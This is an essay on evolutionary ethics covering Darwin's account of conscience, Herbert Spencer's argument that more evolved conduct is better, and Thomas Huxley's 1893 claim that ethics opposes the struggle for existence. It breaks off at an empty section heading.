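# Deriving moral authority from survival value, from Spencer and Huxley to sociobiology

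## The origin of a norm and its authority

Evolutionary ethics is the attempt to justify moral standards by facts about evolution. Its advocates hold that some conduct is right, or better than the alternatives, because it helped living things survive and cooperate, or still does. The English philosopher Herbert Spencer was its most important nineteenth-century advocate, while the biologist Thomas Huxley rejected it. The historian Paul Farber divides the English-speaking debate into three episodes in *The Temptations of Evolutionary Ethics* (1994). The first began after Charles Darwin published his theory in 1859 and lasted until after the First World War. The biologists Julian Huxley and C. H. Waddington then led a revival, and another followed in the 1970s with sociobiology, the study of the evolutionary basis of social behaviour. Most philosophers remained unpersuaded each time.

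Many writers also use the name "evolutionary ethics" for something more modest, an account of how moral feelings arose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Ethics*, for instance, starts from the idea that natural selection disposed human beings to be good. One can believe that and still doubt that evolution justifies any moral standard. Much of the dispute since the 1850s has been about whether explaining how moral feelings arose helps to justify a moral standard.

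### Natural selection, fitness and survival value

Fieser's textbook chapter *Evolution and Ethics* (2001) gives a simple example of natural selection. Two animals have the same parents, but one happens to have longer legs. It runs faster, catches more prey and escapes more predators, so it is more likely to live long enough to breed, and its young tend to inherit its long legs. Even a small advantage can make the trait common. Suppose that long-legged animals leave 2.2 surviving young on average and short-legged ones 2.0, that the young always take after their parents, and that one animal in a hundred has long legs at the start. The ratio of long-legged to short-legged animals then grows by a tenth each generation, and after 49 generations the long-legged animals are in the majority.

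Fitness is an animal's expected reproductive success in a given environment. Survival value is the contribution that a trait or a norm makes to the survival and reproduction of those who have it. In the example, long legs have survival value and raise fitness, but neither term implies merit. On an island with no predators and little food, the extra food needed to grow long legs might outweigh their benefits. The short-legged animals would then be fitter without having improved in any way.

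Behaviour can spread by the same process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* mentions fear, aggression, parental care and cooperation as traits that selection often explains best. Helping others seems harder to explain, since it leaves the helper worse off and benefits someone else. Kin selection favours helping relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes, so a tendency to help can spread even when the helper loses by it. Reciprocity means helping those who are likely to help in return, which benefits the helper as long as the parties meet again and remember. Group selection favours traits that help a group outlast or outgrow groups without them. PhilPapers' *Evolution of Morality*, a guide to the research literature, lists other possible explanations, including sexual selection and accident. It also warns against confusing morality with altruism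 or cooperation, which a species might have without any idea of right and wrong.

### Two questions about repaying favours

Reciprocity explains much of why people hold the norm "repay favours". People who never returned help lost their helpers, those who felt gratitude and guilt made reliable partners, and parents taught their children accordingly. But a man who borrowed money from a neighbour in a bad year might still ask why he should repay it if the neighbour is about to emigrate, nobody else knows of the loan, and he could safely keep the money. His question is about the norm's moral authority, its claim to be followed by someone who asks why they should follow it. Telling him that his ancestors did well out of repaying debts explains why he feels uneasy about keeping the money, but not whether he should act on that unease.

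The two questions are easy to confuse because the same words can express either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a moral philosopher who asks where morality comes from probably wants to know what justifies moral principles, or what obligation is. In *The Sources of Normativity*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard (1992) separated the questions with an imaginary theory, which the blog essay *Normativity and Motivation* (2017) quotes. The theory holds that actions are right if they promote the preservation of the species. Korsgaard asks her audience to consider it from the points of view of an observer who wants to explain what people do and a person who has to act. A theory may satisfy the observer completely and still give the person who has to act no reason to do what it says is right.

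Some hold that a norm's origin supports its authority. They argue that the debtor should pay because repayment is part of what has allowed human beings to live together, and that this record gives the practice authority over him. Others call the origin irrelevant. The article *Evolution to Autonomy* reports Farber's view that biology may explain where acquisitive and religious impulses come from, but that their origins do not settle how we ought to reconcile them. This position usually rests on the is–ought gap, which philosophers credit to David Hume. It holds that no statement of what ought to be follows from factual statements alone. "People who repaid favours left more descendants" implies nothing about what the debtor ought to do without a premise such as "we ought to do what helped our ancestors", which is itself a moral claim. Darwin's critic St George Mivart drew a similar line on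 religious grounds. According to the Encyclopedia.com entry *Evolutionary Ethics*, he allowed that evolution could explain the human body, but he followed Immanuel Kant in keeping moral duty apart from natural causes.

The remaining answer is that the origin undermines the norm. If selection would have left the debtor feeling bound to pay whether or not he really is bound, his feeling is poor evidence that he is. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, which holds that a belief lacks justification because its cause has no connection with its truth. Sober (1998), in *Evolution and ethics*, points out that nobody can consistently claim both that evolution exposes ethics as an illusion and that it justifies particular norms. Anyone who instead claims that evolution supports gratitude but discredits, for example, hostility to strangers needs some further standard to separate them, because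 both have plausible evolutionary explanations.

### Darwin's account of the moral sense

Darwin had thought about the origin of conscience for decades before he published on it. In an early notebook entry, reproduced by the Darwin Correspondence Project, he described the social instincts of animals as a sympathy so active that the individual "forgets itself" and helps others to its own detriment. He gave his full account in chapters 3 and 5 of *The Descent of Man* (1871). He proposed that any animal with well-marked social instincts would inevitably acquire a moral sense once its intellect had developed about as far as the human one. He did not expect every such animal to reach the same morality, and supposed that bees with human minds would recognise duties very different from ours.

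Darwin's account begins with the social instincts. Animals that live in groups enjoy company, feel some sympathy for their fellows and help them, but only if they belong to the same group. Monkeys pick thorns out of one another's fur, and Darwin retells a naturalist's story of a large male baboon that came back down a mountain, facing a pack of dogs, to fetch a young one stranded on a rock. Where living together was an advantage, natural selection could produce such feelings, since the individuals that most enjoyed company would best escape danger and the solitary ones would die in greater numbers.

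Memory and reflection turn these instincts into a conscience. Hunger, anger and fear are strong while they last, but they pass and are hard to call up again. Sympathy may be weaker at a given moment, but it is nearly always there. A man who has stolen food in his hunger, or saved himself and let a companion die, later compares a faded impulse with one he still feels. He is dissatisfied and resolves to act differently in future. Darwin's example is the swallow that migrates in autumn and leaves her late brood to die in the nest. He thought that if she could keep picturing them, she would suffer agonies of remorse once she had arrived and the urge to migrate had gone. He also saw that the desire for another man's property is an awkward case, since it is perhaps as persistent as any. His reply, which is not a strong one, was that the satisfaction of possessing something is usually weaker than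 the desire for it.

Language then allows the members of a community to tell one another how each ought to act for the public good. Their opinion carries weight because sympathy makes people care about praise and blame. Darwin gave public opinion more importance in the second edition of *The Descent of Man* (1874), where he wrote that it became the guide to action "in a paramount degree" rather than "to a large extent", as he had written in 1871. Habit strengthens both the instincts and obedience to the community, until a person does the right thing without a struggle. Darwin thought it probable that children inherit such habits from their parents, a belief that later genetics did not support.

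This account explains how a social animal with a good memory might acquire a conscience, but it leaves open why the most selfless people did not die out. Darwin raised this difficulty in chapter 5. The bravest men, who always came to the front in war, would on average die in larger numbers than the rest, and a man who would sooner die than betray his comrades would often leave no children. Natural selection could hardly increase the number of such men within a single tribe. Darwin suggested some ways round the problem. As people gained foresight, each would learn that help commonly brings help in return, and from this "low motive" he might acquire the habit of helping. Darwin thought praise and blame were a much more powerful influence. A man who risked his life for glory might do more for his tribe by his example than by leaving children with his character. Darwin also came close to kin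 selection, though he applied it to inventiveness rather than virtue. If a clever inventor died childless, the tribe would still include his blood relations, and breeders had found that they could recover the good qualities of a slaughtered animal by breeding from its family.

Darwin's answer was mainly competition between tribes. He argued that a high standard of morality gives a man and his children little or no advantage over others in the same tribe, but that a tribe with many loyal, brave, obedient and sympathetic members, always ready to aid one another, would defeat most other tribes, "and this would be natural selection". This is now called group selection. It fits Darwin's observation that tribes condemned murder, robbery and treachery among their own members but often admired the same acts against outsiders. In civilised nations, he wrote, natural selection apparently does little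 to raise the moral standard, and he credited later progress to approval, habit, example, reason, education and religious feeling.

### Was Darwin explaining morality or justifying it?

The account so far deals with why people have a conscience, and Darwin treated the word "ought" in the same way. In 1871 he wrote that it seems merely to imply "the consciousness of the existence of a persistent instinct", and he saw hardly any metaphor in saying that a pointer ought to point. In 1874 he replaced the persistent instinct with "a rule of conduct, however it may have originated", and added the example that people must once have urged that an insulted gentleman ought to fight a duel. Both versions describe the state of mind of someone who feels bound to do something, without giving that person a reason to do it.

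It is also doubtful whether the earlier version fully describes that state of mind. Korsgaard (2010), in *Reflections on the Evolution of Morality*, complains that recent biological accounts neglect "normative self-government", the capacity to do something because one thinks one ought to. Her complaint also applies to a definition by persistence. A grudge can outlast a friendship, and the person who holds it may know that he ought to drop it.

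At the end of the chapter on the moral sense in *The Descent of Man*, Darwin asked what test to judge conduct by. Utilitarians used the greatest happiness, but Darwin preferred the general good, which he defined as the means by which the greatest possible number of individuals can grow up "in full vigour and health, with all their faculties perfect", under the conditions they live in. He had no doubt that the social instincts of humans and the lower animals had developed by the same steps and for the good of the community. He therefore thought it advisable, "if found practicable", to use the same definition for both and to take the general good as the test of morality.

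The general good in this sense includes health and the full use of one's faculties as well as population size, so it differs from fitness. A tribe that doubled its population by raising sickly children would not clearly have done better. The general good also differs from happiness, although Darwin expected the two usually to coincide, because a contented tribe flourishes better than an unhappy one. In the second edition he added that the greatest-happiness principle is properly a standard of conduct rather than its motive. Someone trying to save a fellow-creature from a fire has no time to think about anyone's pleasure.

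The passage offers little justification for Darwin's standard. He argues that we should judge conduct by the general good because the social instincts developed for the general good, but a utilitarian could accept that premise and keep happiness as the standard. Apart from the convenience of a single definition, his main support is a remark about usage. He says that when a man risks his life for another, it seems more appropriate to say that he acts for the general good than for the general happiness. Darwin seems to have known that his argument was uncertain, because he allowed that the definition might need "some limitation on account of political ethics" without saying what limitation.

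Fieser reads Darwin as founding morality on evolution, with the greatest-happiness principle as the rule of thumb that best fits the conduct evolution has shaped. Farber holds that Darwin mainly wanted to explain the origins of morality, and that in print he avoided using science either to justify accepted beliefs or to challenge them. Farber's reading fits most of the two chapters better, though "avoided" is too strong for the passage on the test of morality. Darwin's own moral judgements also support Farber, because they would be odd for someone who thought that a norm gets its authority from its survival value. Darwin called some customs absurd even where whole peoples felt bound by them. He ranked kindness to animals among the noblest virtues, though he supposed that it owed little or nothing to success in the struggle for life. He even defended aid to the weak, though he believed it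 was bad for the human stock.

The mathematician W. K. Clifford and the critic Leslie Stephen were less cautious than Darwin. In Farber's account, they extended his ideas to justify moral principles that people already accepted. Spencer went further and looked to evolution for guidance on how to live.

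## Herbert Spencer's claim that more evolved conduct is better

Herbert Spencer (1820–1903) was looking for a scientific basis for right and wrong well before Darwin published. He made his first full attempt in *Social Statics* (1851), whose central principle is equal freedom: each person may have as much liberty as is compatible with the same liberty for everyone else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Herbert Spencer*, he reasoned that people become happy by exercising their faculties in their own way and need freedom to do that, but that because they live together, each person's freedom has to leave room for everyone else's. *Social Statics* also described the moral law as the law of the perfect man. Spencer thought that a moral philosopher should reason only about perfectly upright people, just as a geometer assumes that his straight lines are perfectly straight.

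In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), Spencer tried to derive the moral law from evolution. He published the book ahead of its place in his *System of Synthetic Philosophy*, a series that also covered biology, psychology and sociology, because he feared that his health would fail before he reached the ethics. He also thought the subject urgent because moral rules were losing their authority as divine commands, and he expected great harm if the old code decayed before another replaced it.

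### How conduct evolves

Spencer defines conduct as the adjustment of acts to ends. An epileptic's movements during a fit have no purpose, so they are not conduct, but choosing where to walk is. It makes no moral difference whether a man walks to a waterfall or along the seashore, unless he has a companion who has already seen the shore. The choice matters more if the longer path is beyond his companion's strength, and a great deal if the walk would make him miss an appointment on which someone's life depends. Because moral conduct shades into conduct in general in this way, Spencer thought nobody could understand it without first studying how all kinds of living things adjust their acts to ends.

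Spencer started with microscopic animals that swim about at random. They live for a few hours, and ninety-nine in a hundred starve or are eaten. A cuttlefish does better because it can hunt, hide in a cloud of ink and hold its prey with its suckers. An elephant finds food at a distance, defends itself, cools itself in a river and brushes off flies with a branch. More evolved conduct generally lengthens life, but Spencer did not think length alone was an adequate measure. An oyster may outlive a cuttlefish while doing far less in any hour. He therefore proposed measuring life by multiplying its length by its breadth, meaning the amount of activity and experience in it.

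Conduct also evolves in the care of offspring, from fish that merely choose a suitable place for their eggs to human parents who feed and teach their children for years. But neither self-preservation nor parental care can reach its highest form while creatures succeed at each other's expense, as a hawk does when it kills small birds to rear its brood. Conduct that allowed every creature to achieve its ends without obstructing the others would increase the total amount of life, so Spencer counted it as more evolved. He thought human beings could achieve it only in permanently peaceful societies, and he ranked it higher still where people also helped one another.

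Spencer counts an elephant's conduct as more evolved than a cod's because the elephant lives longer and does more, not because it is fitter. He mentions that a cod has to lay a million eggs for two of the young to reach breeding age, whereas elephants rear a few calves with great care. As long as both populations are stable, a pair of either species leaves two surviving offspring on average, so neither has more reproductive success. Natural selection does not favor a longer or more active life for its own sake.

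### Good conduct and the value of life

Spencer next considers how people use the word "good". A good knife cuts, a good umbrella keeps off the rain and a good jump clears the distance. He argues that we also judge conduct by how well it serves its ends. We tell a man who has run across a busy street that he should not have done it, we call a mother good if she looks after her children's health and minds, and above all we call people good if they help others to live. These judgements correspond to his three kinds of end: the agent's own life, the lives of offspring and the lives of other people. Spencer concludes that we call relatively more evolved conduct "good" and less evolved conduct "bad".

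Fitness for an end cannot fully explain why conduct is good, since a skilful poisoner also adjusts his acts to his ends. Spencer would reply that the poisoner achieves one kind of end by defeating another, and that the best conduct furthers the lives of oneself, one's offspring and other people together. But then the goodness of conduct depends on the value of those ends, so Spencer has to explain why anyone should want more life.

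In the chapter *Good and Bad Conduct*, Spencer notes that calling an act good because it preserves life assumes that life is worth having, which a pessimist would deny. He grants that if the pessimist were right, we would have to blame whatever prolongs life. But he thinks that pessimists and optimists both judge life by whether its pleasures outweigh its pains, and disagree only about the result. In his view, even people who expect compensation in an afterlife are weighing pleasures against pains, only over a longer period. He makes an exception for anyone who believes that God created human beings in order to enjoy their misery, and calls such people devil-worshippers.

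Spencer supports the test by imagining that familiar acts had different effects. If wounds felt pleasant and made people stronger, he argues, we would not think of assault as we do now. If picking a man's pocket cheered him up and improved his prospects, theft would not be a crime. Spencer also challenges those who rely on conscience to name an act they know to be right even though it brings more pain than pleasure overall. These examples make it hard to deny that happiness matters, but they do not show that nothing else does. Someone who valued fairness as well as happiness could agree with Spencer about the assault and the theft. That person might also answer his challenge by saying that one should keep a promise to a dying friend even if breaking it would make the survivors slightly happier.

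### Why pleasure should go with survival

Spencer then connects happiness with evolution. He defines pleasure as a feeling we try to bring about and keep, and pain as one we try to get rid of. If a species enjoyed what injured it and disliked what kept it alive, its members would persist in the harmful acts, avoid the helpful ones and soon die out. The surviving species must therefore be those in which, on average, pleasure accompanies acts that sustain life and pain accompanies acts that damage it. He finds the same relation in organisms that feel nothing, since a plant whose roots grew away from moisture would die.

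Spencer also thought that pleasure itself strengthens the body and that pain weakens it. One of his examples is an experiment by the French physiologist Claude Bernard, who drained a dog's bile outside its body to observe the flow. The bile flowed normally while Bernard petted the dog and stopped when he spoke to it angrily.

Spencer did not number the steps of his argument, but it relies on six premises:

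1. Conduct is more evolved the more it lengthens and fills out the lives of the agent, the agent's offspring and other people.
2. Evolution tends towards such conduct, which would be complete in a permanently peaceful society whose members helped one another.
3. People call conduct good when it achieves these ends well.
4. Life is worth preserving only if it brings more pleasure than pain.
5. Life does bring more pleasure than pain, or will do so as evolution continues.
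6. Pleasure generally accompanies what sustains life, and pain what damages it, because creatures with the opposite tendencies died out.

He concludes that more evolved conduct is better.

Spencer uses evolution as evidence in the sixth premise. If selection has matched our pleasures to what keeps us alive, biology can help us find out what will make us happy. His standard of value comes from the fourth premise, which a utilitarian could accept without knowing anything about evolution. That premise is a claim about what is worth having, so Spencer does not try to derive values from facts alone.

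In other passages, Spencer seems to treat evolution itself as the standard. He writes that the goal towards which conduct naturally evolves is also the ideal standard for judging it. In a later chapter he reasons that every bodily function exists because evolution produced it to meet some need of life, and that performing each function is therefore "in a sense, a moral obligation". Someone who read only these passages would think that being a product of evolution was enough to make something binding.

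One can decide between the two readings by imagining a society whose conduct is highly evolved but whose members are miserable. Spencer would have to count this society a failure, because he says that conduct should preserve the individual, the family and society only on the assumption that life brings more happiness than misery. He also asks whether evolution has been a mistake, which he could not have asked if evolution were his ultimate standard. His considered view is that evolution is evidence of what is better, although he often writes as if it were the standard itself. G. E. Moore, who in 1903 accused him of confusing "better" with "more evolved", also noticed that this chapter makes him a hedonist, someone who holds that pleasure is the only ultimate good.

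On this reading the argument depends heavily on the claim that pleasure exceeds pain, and Spencer does little to establish it. The selection argument concerns only which acts are pleasant, so it doesn't show how much pleasure there is overall. Hunger and fear could keep an animal alive through a mostly unpleasant life. Spencer's own example of the cod is a difficult case for the claim, because if the young can feel anything, nearly all of them die before they have enjoyed much. Spencer does suggest that no faculty can go on developing once its exercise brings more pain than pleasure. That might limit the pain caused by an animal's own activities, but it would not limit the pain of being eaten.

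### Absolute and relative ethics

Spencer wanted to deduce moral rules from the conditions of life instead of collecting observations about which acts had turned out well. He compared this to astronomy, which progressed from recording the planets' positions to explaining why gravity must take them there. One long example began with a surgeon who ties the main artery of a limb, so that the limb wastes faster than the body can repair it. A man also wastes away if he is forced to work without enough food or if someone keeps stealing his wages. Paying him in bad coin, bribing the judge who hears his complaint or slandering him so that he loses business all interfere with his ability to support himself. Spencer concluded that such acts are wrong because of their effects, regardless of the law.

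Exact rules of this kind would apply to ideal people, and Spencer called the study of these rules absolute ethics. An absolutely right act causes no pain to anyone, either immediately or later. His main example is a healthy mother nursing a healthy infant. She enjoys feeding the child, the child enjoys being fed and grows, and both would suffer if she stopped. Other examples are a father romping with his son and a passer-by steadying someone about to fall. Most human acts cause some pain, and the best of these are only relatively right, meaning they are the least wrong acts available. An employer who dismisses a thieving servant hurts the servant but prevents greater harm. Sometimes nobody can tell which act is least wrong. Spencer describes a merchant facing ruin who wonders whether to ask a friend for a loan. The loan may save the merchant's family and creditors, or it may ruin the friend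 as well.

Spencer defended the study of ideal cases by analogy with mechanics. Nobody could have found the law of the lever without first imagining a perfectly rigid bar on a support with no width, and engineers can then allow for bending and friction. In the same way, he thought, a code for fully adapted people in a fully evolved society would help imperfect people estimate what is relatively right. He insisted that the ideal person and the ideal society have to arise together, because a completely truthful man among treacherous neighbours would soon be ruined.

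Engineers have measured how friction changes the behaviour of a lever, but Spencer has no comparable rule for calculating how far dishonest neighbours should change a man's conduct. Following the ideal code more closely may leave a man with such neighbours worse off than ordinary caution would. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick doubted that anyone could even work out the code of perfect beings. Spencer's definition of an absolutely right act is also odd. Many mothers find nursing painful in the first weeks. According to Spencer, a mother who continues despite the pain does something partly wrong, while one who feels no pain does something absolutely right, even though both children get the same milk.

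### The end of the conflict between self and others

If absolutely right conduct is free of pain, it cannot include painful sacrifices, so Spencer had to explain how people could stop needing to make them. He thought egoism and altruism were both indispensable, because social life cannot last if people ignore one another's welfare, and people who neglect themselves come to harm that burdens others. He saw the two as being in compromise for now, but predicted they would eventually be reconciled. Many parents already show how this could happen, because they look after their children out of love and do not think of it as a sacrifice.

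The prediction depends on the growth of sympathy. Spencer argued that sympathy cannot grow far where there is much suffering, because very sympathetic people would be in constant pain or would become callous. He expected that as wars cease, birth rates fall and people come to enjoy their work, there will be more happiness for others to share in. Sympathy will then bring more pleasure than pain, so it will strengthen and reduce suffering further. In the end people will want to help others as a daily need.

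Spencer expected that by then there would be little helping left to do. Family life would keep its place, with children caring for aged parents in return, but public service would require fewer and fewer sacrifices. Fires, floods and shipwrecks would still provide occasions for heroism. The rest of the time, people would hold back from helping so that others could have the pleasure of it, and would refuse to let anyone give up too much for them. He denied that this would be selfishness in disguise, because a fully sympathetic person would think only about the other person's happiness, just as a miser enjoys having money but thinks only about the money.

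The prediction rests on a claim that any activity compatible with staying alive can become pleasant if circumstances require people to keep doing it. This makes the reconciliation easier to imagine, but it also weakens Spencer's case for a free and peaceful society. A society that demanded obedience for long enough might produce people who enjoyed obeying. Spencer could reply that a warlike society would still hurt its victims, including its enemies, but this objection would not apply to a peaceful despotism whose subjects were content.

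### The reading of Spencer as a liberal utilitarian

The Stanford entry *Herbert Spencer* rejects the common picture of him as a crude social Darwinist. It presents him as a liberal utilitarian, who judges by the general happiness but thinks firm individual rights are the best way to achieve it. When the philosopher J. S. Mill implied in *Utilitarianism* that Spencer opposed the doctrine, Spencer wrote to him in protest. He said that happiness was the ultimate end but should not be people's immediate aim. They should follow rules derived from the conditions of life, without calculating the happiness at stake each time. The chief rule was equal freedom, and rights to life and liberty followed from it.

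On this interpretation, evolution mainly explains how people came to value those rights. Acts that bring pleasure become associated with approval, and parents pass the association on to their children until it feels like a direct perception of right and wrong. Societies whose members respect one another's freedom also cooperate better and outlast the rest. Spencer's later remark to Thomas Huxley that the fittest are not necessarily the best also supports this interpretation, as does his reputation among early readers. A. G. Sinclair, for example, concluded in a 1907 German study of Sidgwick and Spencer that Spencer was an evolutionary hedonist and not an ethical evolutionist.

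Mill and Spencer still disagreed about how firm the rules should be. Mill replied that he could not regard any of them as necessary or without exception, and he would have overridden a right if enough happiness depended on it. Spencer would not have, but his position is consistent only if respecting rights always produces the most happiness in the long run, which would be very hard to prove.

Spencer was less rigid about some of the rights he had once defended. In *Social Statics* he held that private ownership of land violated equal freedom, and that citizens had a right to withdraw from the state and stop paying for it. He also supported universal suffrage as a protection against bad government. He later gave up all these positions. According to *Herbert Spencer*, he dropped public ownership of land because he came to think it would reduce the general welfare, not because he had found a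 mistake in the deduction from equal freedom. An ordinary utilitarian would also decide the matter by its consequences.

The utilitarian reading is convincing as an account of Spencer's ultimate standard. It does less to support his practical conclusions, such as his opposition to state aid for the poor. A utilitarian can be badly wrong about what makes people happy, and Spencer's confidence in his rules came from his beliefs about evolution.

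### Do our pleasures still match what keeps us alive?

The selection argument explains well why burns hurt, suffocation is terrifying and hungry people enjoy food. But Spencer's definition of pleasure makes the argument look stronger than it is. If pleasure is whatever feeling a creature tries to keep, selection will favour creatures that pursue useful things. It does not follow that these creatures enjoy those things in the sense that makes life worth living. An addict, for example, may go to great lengths to get a drug he no longer likes.

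Many pleasures also have little to do with survival, or work against it. People enjoy drinking to excess and find healthy habits tedious. Sidgwick pointed out that a preference for harmful things can persist if a species has other advantages that outweigh it. He saw no evidence that cultivated people with many keen pleasures live longer than people with a dull routine. Pain can be equally useless, as when someone dying of cancer is in agony but can do nothing to save themselves. Because people usually die of cancer after they have had their children, selection has had little opportunity to remove this pain.

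Spencer qualified his claim with "on the average", and he himself discussed the drunkard and the gambler. He explained their behavior partly by saying that they attend to immediate pleasures and ignore remote consequences. He also argued that human feelings had developed for a life of wandering and fighting, and had not yet adapted to settled work and trade. He thought bodily sensations were still fairly reliable, but the emotions were badly out of adjustment, partly because nations continued to fight one another while their citizens were supposed to live in peace. This plausibly explains many harmful desires, but it also means that pleasure is least reliable as a guide in social life, where most moral questions arise. Spencer called the mismatch temporary, which it will be only if human nature can change faster than society does.

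### Does evolution lead to fuller lives?

Spencer believed that all evolution goes from the simple and uniform to the complex and varied, in stars and societies as well as in animals. His series from microscopic swimmers to elephants consists of species that are alive at the same time, so it does not show simpler animals giving way to more complex ones, as oysters have not given way to cuttlefish. Some lines have become simpler. Tapeworms descend from free-living worms and have lost their gut, and they do very well in other animals' intestines. Greater complexity need not bring a fuller life either, as when a society becomes more complex by developing an arms industry.

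Spencer's evidence for progress among human beings is worse. He compared what he called higher and lower races by their food, clothing, houses and occupations, and treated the differences as stages in the evolution of conduct. These are differences in wealth and technique, which people can acquire within a lifetime, so they do not show that one people has a more evolved nature than another.

In Spencer's theory of how societies develop, growing groups come into conflict, and war forces them to accept strict hierarchies. The victorious societies become large and stable, trade and contracts spread within them, and the state gradually confines itself to preventing violence and fraud. Finally government disappears. But he thought that any society could slip back, and *Herbert Spencer* reports that by the end of his life he was much less confident that industrial societies would avoid war. Because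 his standard was happiness, he could still have said that peaceful cooperation was best even if nobody ever achieved it, but he could no longer have claimed that people who followed his ideal code were only anticipating where evolution would take them.

### The inheritance of acquired characters

Spencer's predictions about human nature relied on the inheritance of acquired characters, the theory that parents can pass on changes they underwent during their own lives. A man who often restrained his temper or took pleasure in helping would have children slightly more disposed to do the same. Over many generations, life in a peaceful society would turn useful habits into instincts. Darwin accepted such inheritance too, but Spencer gave it a larger role. In *The Factors of Organic Evolution* (1886) he argued that it became more important than natural selection as mental and moral capacities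 developed, and he defended it again in *The Inadequacy of "Natural Selection"* (1893).

Later genetics did not support this theory. A blacksmith's children do not inherit the muscles he built up at work, and a patient man's children do not inherit the patience he learned, so living in peace does not by itself make the next generation more peaceable by nature. Natural selection could do so only if people with stronger sympathies regularly left more children, or if groups with many such people replaced other groups. Spencer expected societies that protected their members' rights to replace those that did not, but he also held that success in war favours strict discipline, so competition between societies might select for obedience instead of sympathy.

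Spencer could have fallen back on culture. Parents, schools and laws pass on what earlier generations learned, and they can do it much faster than selection. This would preserve much of his account of moral progress, including the gradual recognition of rights. But teaching has to begin again with every child, and a single generation can abandon what it was taught. A child born in a peaceful society would inherit much the same temperament as one born in a warlike society, and would also have to learn self-restraint. Spencer's reconciliation of egoism and altruism requires that people no longer need to make that effort.

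## Thomas Huxley's claim that ethics opposes the struggle for existence

In his Romanes Lecture, "Evolution and Ethics", given at Oxford on 18 May 1893, the zoologist Thomas Huxley (1825–1895) claimed that societies make moral progress by resisting the struggle for existence. He had defended Darwin's theory in public for more than thirty years. Goslee (2004), in *Evolution, Ethics, and Equivocation*, reports that some people thought Huxley had given up evolution altogether, and that others almost welcomed him as a convert to orthodox religion. Before the lecture, Huxley had written to George Romanes, the founder of the lectures, that he worried about openly clashing with either orthodoxy or Spencer, though he joked that his wife had read the text twice without finding a heresy. In 1894 he answered his critics in a long introductory essay, the *Prolegomena*.

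As a young man, Huxley had been more willing to treat nature as a moral teacher. *Jungle versus Garden* quotes an 1855 letter in which he hoped to teach working men to be clean and temperate because there were laws of nature that they must obey "under penalties". By 1888 he had concluded that nature is neither moral nor immoral. He argued that a deer's body is as well made for escaping a wolf as the wolf's is for catching the deer, so anyone who sees goodness in the first ought to see wickedness in the second.

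### The cosmic process and the ethical process

Huxley used "the cosmic process" to mean all natural change, from the formation of stars to the growth of a bean. In living things it is chiefly the struggle for existence, in which organisms produce more young than the food supply can support and those best suited to the conditions survive. Huxley admired the process as a mechanism but thought it also produced pain, which increased as animals became more complex. He believed civilised people suffered most because they could regret the past and dread the future.

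Huxley thought that human beings had won the struggle for existence partly through qualities they share with "the ape and the tiger". Our ancestors grabbed what they could, held on to it and turned ferocious when anyone opposed them. These habits served them well, but Huxley claimed that all the qualities he listed became defects once people began to live under laws. Civilised people now call such impulses sins, punish many of the resulting acts as crimes and, he remarked, sometimes execute a man who would once have been among the fittest. His claim is too broad, because his list also includes sociability and curiosity, which no society could do without.

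In the ethical process, law, custom and sympathy restrain the struggle for existence within society. Huxley traced this process to the kind of understanding wolves need to hunt together, not to attack one another during the chase. Human groups went further and used their combined strength against anyone who broke the rules. They later learned to distinguish deliberate wrongs from accidents, and some provided a sanctuary where a man who had killed unintentionally could escape the dead man's avenger.

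As people came to think that rewards and punishments should depend on motive, they found it harder to see justice in nature. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother without knowing who they were, and was ruined anyway. Huxley described two ancient attempts to justify such misfortunes. Indian philosophers explained present misfortune as the result of what the sufferer had done in earlier lives, while the Stoics held that a rational and perfectly good principle governs everything and that evil is therefore unreal or somehow useful. Huxley objected that many animals suffer without being able to learn from it. He also thought both traditions ended up advising people to withdraw from ordinary desires, which he compared to fleeing a battlefield.

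Huxley wanted people to resist the struggle for existence rather than withdraw from it. Science had given them much more control over their surroundings than the ancients had, and he thought that a species that had turned wolves into sheepdogs ought to be able to do something to curb its own savage instincts. He did not expect complete success, because those instincts had formed over millions of years and would not disappear in a few centuries.

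### Two charges against the "ethics of evolution"

Huxley thought that the advocates of evolutionary ethics were probably right about where moral feelings came from. He first objected that immoral feelings had evolved too. He said that the thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist. If the evolution of sympathy justified generosity, the evolution of greed would also justify theft.

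Sympathy may have done more than greed to help human beings survive, as an advocate of basing ethics on survival might reply, but in some places successful raiders have surely left more descendants than their peaceful neighbours. If survival value decided the matter, raiding would have been right in those places. Most people would still call it wrong, and they would need some other reason. Huxley compared moral judgement with the appreciation of beauty. We may one day learn how the sense of beauty evolved, but that will not make anything look more or less beautiful.

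This charge works against anyone who thinks a feeling has moral authority because it evolved. It applies to the passages where Spencer treats the products of evolution as binding, but not to his considered view, which takes happiness as the standard. Someone who holds that view can say theft is worse than generosity because it makes people less happy.

Huxley's second charge was against the phrase "survival of the fittest". He suspected that people hear "fittest" as "best", and so assume that the struggle that improved plants and animals will also improve human society. But which organisms are fittest depends on the conditions. If the northern hemisphere grew much colder, the surviving plants might be lichens, diatoms (microscopic algae) and the tiny organisms that turn snow red. If it grew much hotter, only species that thrive in tropical jungle might survive in the Thames valley. The survivors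 would be the fittest in either case, but we would have no reason to think them better than the oaks and people they had replaced.

Spencer accepted this point. He had written some twenty years earlier that size, strength and sagacity usually reduce fertility, and that a species can therefore benefit from losing them. The example of the lichens is still a good answer to people who treat success as proof of merit. It does not show that the fittest and the best are always different, and a believer in progress could say that the two coincide under present conditions, but only by knowing what is best without relying on fitness.

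### The "fanatical individualism" of the day

Huxley's political target was the "fanatical individualism" of his time. He complained that its supporters treated self-assertion as a right and forgot their duties to the state. They seriously debated whether a community might compel a member to contribute to its upkeep, or even stop him from doing his best to destroy it. Huxley replied that anyone who enjoys the benefits of a society owes something to the people who laboriously built it. He thought its members should help one another, and that it should aim at "the fitting of as many as possible to survive".

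Huxley named no individualists, but Spencer, who had once defended a citizen's right to stop paying for the state, recognised himself in the description. It fits Spencer only in part, since he also looked forward to a society in which people helped one another gladly.

Huxley's argument works against individualists who say that competition must be good for society because it has been good for plants and animals, but not against those who say that taxes make people poorer or that state aid discourages saving. These are claims about consequences, and Huxley would have needed evidence about taxes and poor relief to answer them.

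### The garden and the colony

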